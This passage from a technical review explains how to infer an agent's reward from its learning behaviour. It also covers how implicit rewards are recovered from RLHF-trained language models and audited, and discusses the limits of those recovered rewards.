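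They also compared their method with the earlier one by Jacq and colleagues on four kinds of learner. The newer method recovered the weights in all four cases, including for learners that don't follow a gradient. The earlier method failed on a gradient-based learner and needed more steps for two others. On the hopping robot, the newer method found a useful reward and the earlier one failed. The newer method had an advantage in that test, because its observer only had to weigh two relevant features, the distance moved and the size of the action, while the earlier method's observer had to fit a neural network. On the reaching arm, the newer method's reward led to slower learning.

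### When the policy's parameters are hidden

An observer of the cart can measure the gains directly, but a learner's parameters may be the weights of a neural network, which the observer cannot see. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimate these parameters from actions alone in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*. One run contains too few actions to estimate a policy, so they group 15 successive runs into a bundle and fit one policy to each bundle. They treat the differences between successive fitted policies as estimates of the learner's steps, and train a second neural network to learn the reward that would explain those steps.

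The method handles the trade-off between learning rate and reward by assuming that the rate is known and small. It depends more on the rate being small than on its exact value, because the runs in a bundle must come from nearly the same policy. The formula that the second network minimises doesn't include the rate, so the network's output is still multiplied by it. The method therefore normalises the output before comparing it with the true reward.

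Larger bundles reduce the sampling error but mix policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues prove a bound that includes both effects, but it is of little use for their own experiment because, with a discount factor of 0.999 and bundles of 15, it limits the error only if consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.00002.

The experiment used a seven-by-seven grid with a reward of 20 at the goal and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. A new agent trained on the reward inferred from 5,000 runs of 15 moves scored 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the original. With other network structures for the fitted policies, the score ranged from 46.9 to 57.9. The first 750 runs were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward, so an observer can start inferring it before the agent has finished learning.

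### Learners with vanishing regret

Few observers know the learning rule this precisely. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what the observer can infer from knowing only that the agent learns successfully. They start with an agent that faces the same choice over and over, so there is only one state. Its regret after T rounds is

T·R(a*) - Σ R(a_t)

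where a* is the best action and a_t is the action taken in round t. An agent has vanishing average regret, or is "no-regret", if its regret divided by T goes to zero. It may make mistakes forever, as long as they become rare or cheap enough.

The observer can find good actions by guessing in every round that the agent's previous action is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the first guess falls short of the best action by at most 1, and every later guess falls short by as much as the agent did one round earlier. The observer's total shortfall is therefore at most 1 plus the agent's regret. If the regret after 10,000 rounds is 100, the observer's average shortfall is at most 0.0101 per round.

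For several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the last action seen in each state and give a bound equal to the number of states plus the regret. The bound allows for one blind guess per state, each losing at most 1 in reward. But a blind guess can lead somewhere the agent can't leave, where it may lose the reward of every later round, so the bound can't hold in every environment.

An observer cannot recover the full reward, even with one state. Consider an agent with two actions that always takes the first. Its regret is zero whether the rewards are (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). Whatever the observer predicts, the estimate is off by at least 0.25 per round in one of the two cases, so the total error grows in proportion to T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. As in Amin and Singh's work, the problem arises because the agent may be indifferent between its actions.

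This agent never explores, which the definition allows, but most real learners do. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* studies learners that try options partly because they are uncertain about them, and its workshop version gives reward estimates that converge to the true rewards for a class of such learners. One common rule adds a bonus of √(2·log t/n) to the average reward of an option tried n times in t rounds, and picks the option with the highest total. With two options and 10,000 rounds, this learner tries the worse one about 60 times if it is worse by 0.5, and about 310 times if it is worse by 0.2. An observer who knows the rule can infer the difference from the count. The later version proves that, for any learner, the accuracy of the estimated rewards depends on how much the learner explores.

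### Learners that approach a noisy policy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues infer more from a learner that chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward divided by a fixed temperature, and whose estimates approach the true rewards. The observer treats the frequencies of the agent's past actions as its final policy. Multiplying the logarithms of these frequencies by the temperature again gives the rewards up to a constant.

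The early choices distort the frequencies, but their share of the data shrinks. Suppose one option is better by 1, the temperature is 1, and after t rounds the agent underestimates the difference by 1/√t. Without sampling noise, the observer would infer a difference of 0.81 after 100 rounds and 0.98 after 10,000. In general, if the learner's total estimation error grows as √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error goes to zero. The bound on the observer's error also contains a factor that grows as the rarest action becomes rarer.

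With several states, the same method recovers the value of each action up to one unknown number per state. Errors count for less in states that the agent rarely visits.

| What the observer wants | Vanishing average regret | Approaching a noisy policy |
|---|---|---|
| A good action | Possible | Conjectured |
| The noisy policy that the reward implies | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The value of every action, up to a constant | Impossible in general | Possible |

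With one state, the stronger result below the two conjectured entries implies only weaker versions of them. For example, if every reward estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 0.02 worse than the best one. The full conjectures concern total errors that grow as √T without the factor for rare actions, and they cover several states as well as one.

### Discarding the early data

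An observer who doesn't trust any model of how the agent learns can ignore the early rounds, where learning affects the agent's choices most. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, study an agent that picks one of several options in each round, such as which film to recommend. The options' features change from round to round, and the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen option's features. Their method, which they call suffix imitation, discards the first T of N rounds and looks for the weights that best predict the remaining choices.

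Discarding more data leaves fewer mistakes but also fewer choices to learn from. If the agent errs with a probability of at most η after the first T rounds, the bound on the observer's loss is proportional to

1/(1 - 2η) · 1/√(N - T)

apart from logarithmic factors. The bound requires η to be below one half. Suppose the agent's regret after T rounds is at most √T and every mistake costs at least 0.1. On average it then errs in at most 10/√T of the first T rounds, which falls below one half after 400 rounds. Kong and colleagues also assume that the error rate never rises, so the later rounds are at least as good. As N grows, the observer's loss then shrinks at about 1/√N, the same rate as the average regret of a typical learner that sees its rewards.

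In simulations with 200 options, 50 features and 10,000 rounds, the observer's error was lowest when it discarded about 4,000 rounds, and high when it kept every round or discarded nearly all of them. With the best cut-off, the observer estimated the direction of the weights about as well as the learner did. The method worked even though one assumption of the proof didn't hold, since the simulations drew the options at random and two of them could be almost equally good.

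Suffix imitation discards the exploration that reveals how much worse the other options are. This is sensible if the observer doesn't know how the agent explores and the options vary enough for the later choices to determine the weights. If an agent faces the same two options every day and settles on one, its later choices show which one it prefers but not by how much.

### Paying the agent

An observer who can intervene can learn about an agent's rewards without waiting for informative mistakes. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the observer add a payment to each action and assumes only that the agent's regret stays small when payments count as part of its reward. The payments can distinguish between the two explanations of the agent that always takes the first action. If the observer pays an extra 0.6 for the second action, an agent with rewards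 (0.5, 0.5) must eventually switch to it to keep its regret small, while an agent with rewards (1, 0) must stay with the first.

Raising the payment until the agent switches may not reveal the exact difference, because a learner responds to its whole history and may react late. If it has already earned 100 more than any single action would have, it can behave almost arbitrarily for the next 100 rounds without any regret.

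Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the payments in every round. The observer lowers the payment for each action in proportion to how likely the agent was to take it, then restores the total so that payments average 1 per action. If an action is still too attractive, the agent takes it more often, so its payment falls further. Over time, the average payments make all actions equally good. For two actions worth 0.7 and 0.3, the average payments approach 0.8 and 1.2, which brings the total for each action to 1.5. From the difference in payments, the observer concludes that the first action is better by 0.4.

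The number of rounds needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. With several agents, the observer studies one at a time, signalling to the others which action to take and paying them to comply. The number of rounds then grows polynomially with the number of action combinations, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

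The payments provide a unit of measurement, so the scale of the rewards is no longer arbitrary. How much an agent likes the things it can't influence is still unknown. With one agent, this unknown is a constant added to all its rewards, and with several, it is any amount that depends only on what the other agents do.

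## Reading a reward out of a language model's behaviour

An inferred reward is easier to check for a language model than for a monkey or a taxi driver, whose true objectives nobody knows. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and developers often adjust these probabilities using a reward model, a second network that scores answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. An experimenter who ran the training still has the reward model and can compare its score for each answer with the inferred reward.

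### A reward in the ratio of two probabilities

Training usually starts from a reference model that already writes fluent text. For a prompt x and an answer y, it maximises the average over the model's answers of

r(x, y) - β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

where r is the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The second term penalises the model for moving away from the reference, and β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

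π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β·log Z(x)

This is the log-policy formula for a noisy agent, with the whole answer as a single action and the reference model as the starting point. The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt does not change the trained model, so the observer can compare the rewards of two answers to the same prompt but not those of answers to different prompts.

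Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a polite one and a rude one, and β = 0.5:

| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Reward used in training | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before training | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability after training | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| β times the log-ratio | 0.75 | -0.25 |

The log-ratios differ by 1, as the rewards do, and adding 0.25 to both gives the rewards. Training more than quadrupled the probability of a polite answer, but the trained model is still rude more often than not, so an observer without the reference model might conclude that training had rewarded rudeness.

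Rafailov and colleagues use the formula to train models without a separate reward model. They assume that the log odds of a person preferring one answer to another equal the difference between the answers' rewards, so when the rewards differ by 1, 73% of people prefer the answer with the higher reward. The Z(x) term cancels in the difference, so developers can fit the language model's own probabilities directly to people's choices. If 73% of people preferred the polite answer, this method would also raise its probability from 10% to 45%.

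### What the formula requires

Besides the reference model, the observer needs β, which sets the scale, and training must have reached its optimum. If the developers had stopped when the polite answer reached 30%, the log-ratios would differ by only 0.67. Stopping early generally doesn't shrink all differences in proportion, so the error is more than a change of units. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only answers that the language model produces, so an answer that the reference model almost never gives may get hardly any training.

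The formula also gives a reward when the model was not trained on one. Suppose someone trains the reference model to imitate a collection of old letters, without scoring any answers. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities is still a reward for which the new model is optimal, provided both models give every answer some probability. Like the cost (u + Kx)² for the cart, such a reward exists for any behaviour, so finding it is not evidence that the model was trained on a reward.

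Even after a model is trained on preferences, its log-ratio can rank new answers poorly. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested implicit rewards in five settings that differed from the training data and found that accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by up to 7%. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the log-ratio of an eight-billion-parameter model was higher for the better of two answers 55.4% of the time. A strong separate reward model reached 70.0%, and guessing would give 50%. The two models had different training data, so the formula alone doesn't explain the gap.

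### Recovering a known reward from samples

An observer who sees only the answers, not their probabilities, can still estimate the ratio. In the example, if each model gives one answer, and one is polite and the other rude, the odds are 7.4 to 1 that the trained model wrote the polite one. The logarithm of these odds is 2, and multiplying it by β gives the reward difference of 1. A classifier that learns which of the two models wrote an answer therefore also learns the reward, up to its scale and the term that depends on the prompt.

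Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, applied this idea to Llama-2-7B, an open model. They trained it against five known reward models in turn. For each prompt, they sampled one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and fitted a new network to pick out the trained model's answer. The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known ones and ordered 84 to 88% of answer pairs the same way.

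Beigi and colleagues then trained the original model again, this time on the recovered reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model to the first trained model in 46 to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean neither was better. A model trained on the recovered reward therefore behaves much like one trained on the known reward, even though the two rewards don't match exactly.

An earlier experiment shows why a recovered reward has to be compared with the training reward itself. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) used a toxicity classifier as the known reward for two small models, of 70 and 410 million parameters, and recovered rewards from them with a maximum margin method. The reward recovered from the larger model matched human labels on about 85% of 500 test sentences but agreed with the training classifier on only 72.0%. A failed reward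 recovered from the smaller model called every sentence harmless and still agreed with the classifier on 64.2%.

In 14.6% of cases, the reward recovered from the larger model was right about a sentence and the training classifier was wrong. This suggests that the method learned what people call toxic rather than what this classifier rewarded. The reason may be that the successful runs seem to have used online comments, which people had labelled as toxic or harmless, in place of the model's answers before and after training. A classifier fitted to such comments would learn to recognise toxicity even if no language model were involved.

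Recovery failed when RLHF had barely changed how toxic the model's answers were, because the log-ratio is then close to zero for every answer and there is little to recover.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained the models again on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the original training had lowered the probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7%, and the recovered reward lowered it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the original training had lowered it from 23.7% to 22.2%, and the recovered reward lowered it to 22.3%. The result for the larger model is weak evidence, because a reward with almost no effect would have produced a similar figure.

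### How far recovered rewards disagree

A reward that is better at sorting answers can be further from the one used in training. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, give extra weight to what they call failures, which are answers that the current reward misjudges or pairs that it scores almost equally. They measure the distance between the recovered and known rewards after removing differences of scale and constant shifts, so that 0 means the same reward and 2 the opposite one. These are the results of three maximum entropy methods for a model with 410 million parameters. The F1 score measures how well each reward separates toxic from harmless text, with 1 as the best possible score:

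| Extra weight on | F1 score | Distance from the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with known labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from small margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's text, the last method has the smallest distance, but in the paper's table its distance is one of the largest. Patel and colleagues also argue that stricter requirements on failures can't increase the distance, because they shrink the set of possible rewards. This doesn't follow, since a smaller set may leave out the true reward.

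The better classifier may still be more useful. When another small model was trained on a reward recovered by a standard method, about 9% of its answers were toxic, compared with 6% for a method that emphasised failures. Training on the known reward reduced this to 4%.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the smaller model, eight of the saved rewards had F1 scores above 0.80 but scored sentences differently, some penalising toxic sentences heavily and others mainly rewarding harmless ones. They suggest that this range reflects the variety of human preferences. But all eight rewards came from the same data, so their differences show that the data don't determine a single reward, rather than that people want different things.

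Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore used the Bayesian approach in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained models to avoid toxic text, again with a classifier as the known reward, and collected answers from before and after training. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features that a network computes from the text. They updated the distribution over the weights in five rounds, each with new pairs of answers.

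The average recovered reward scored the trained model's answer above the original model's in 75.2% of pairs for a one-billion-parameter model and 77.3% for an eight-billion-parameter model. When the known reward scored helpfulness instead, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

For the smaller model, fitting in a single round gave an accuracy of 76.0%, slightly above the 75.2% after five rounds, but a far wider distribution. Training on the recovered rewards revealed a larger difference. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which aren't toxic but don't continue the text sensibly. With rewards from later rounds, its text stayed coherent and toxicity fell about as much as with the known reward. The first reward was inaccurate for answers unlike those used to fit it, and training then made such answers common.

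Bou and colleagues take the narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is disappearing. This is hard to judge because their approximation treats the weights as independent. In the cart example, the data determine only the sum of s11 and q12. Such an approximation would give a narrow range for each, although either could take very different values if the other changed to keep the sum the same. Narrow ranges therefore don't rule out a very different reward that fits equally well.

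### Training signal, summary of behaviour or goal

A recovered reward might be the signal that developers used in training, a summary of how the model behaves on the tested prompts, or a goal that the network represents and pursues. It can be one of these without being the others. For example, the model that imitates old letters has a log-ratio reward that summarises how it differs from the reference model, but it was trained without a reward.

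The evidence best supports treating the recovered reward as a summary of behaviour. Recovered rewards distinguish the trained model's answers from the original's much better than chance, and the better ones produce similar behaviour when another model trains on them. But the summary holds only for prompts and answers like those in the data. In Bou and colleagues' tests, the reward's uncertainty rose with an answer's distance from the data, with a correlation of 0.989. Adding irrelevant keywords to the prompts also raised the uncertainty. An auditor can therefore use high uncertainty as a warning that the reward may not apply.

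The evidence that the recovered reward is the training signal is weaker, and it comes from favourable conditions. Beigi and colleagues had the original model, knew that training had penalised departures from it, and could sample as many answers as they wanted. Even so, the rewards they recovered only partly matched the known ones. They state that their method doesn't need the exact training reward, only one that explains how the behaviour changed. An outside observer may not have the original model, in which case errors in the assumed model of behaviour can distort the recovered reward further.

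None of these experiments shows that the recovered reward is a goal inside the network. The observer computes the reward from text, using either a separate network or features from the model before training. Two networks with identical output probabilities have the same log-ratio, even if one searches for answers that score well and the other has only learned habits. Mindermann and Armstrong's planner that ignores its reward would pass every test described here.

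Evidence for a goal has to come from inside the trained network. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) looked for it using probes, simple models that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. In one task, they rewarded language models for writing positive text about films, using a list of words that people had rated from very negative to very positive. They estimated the feedback implicit in the network's activity by measuring how much the activity changed when "great" or "awful" replaced "okay" in the same sentence. They then trained a probe to predict this estimate and compared its predictions with the true feedback.

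A match would show that the network's activity contains information about the feedback, but not that the network aims for positive feedback, because a model needs to distinguish praise from criticism to write either. The method also takes the sign of the estimate from the known feedback, counting changes towards "great" as positive and changes towards "awful" as negative, so the probe alone can't show which of the two the network prefers.

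*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to identifying a goal. Probes of a language model agent recovered its estimates of its own location and its goal's location, and plans several steps long. But that goal was a place in the agent's environment, not a reward from training. To show that a recovered reward is the network's own goal, an experimenter would have to find that reward in the trained model's activity, alter it there, and show that the model's answers change to match.
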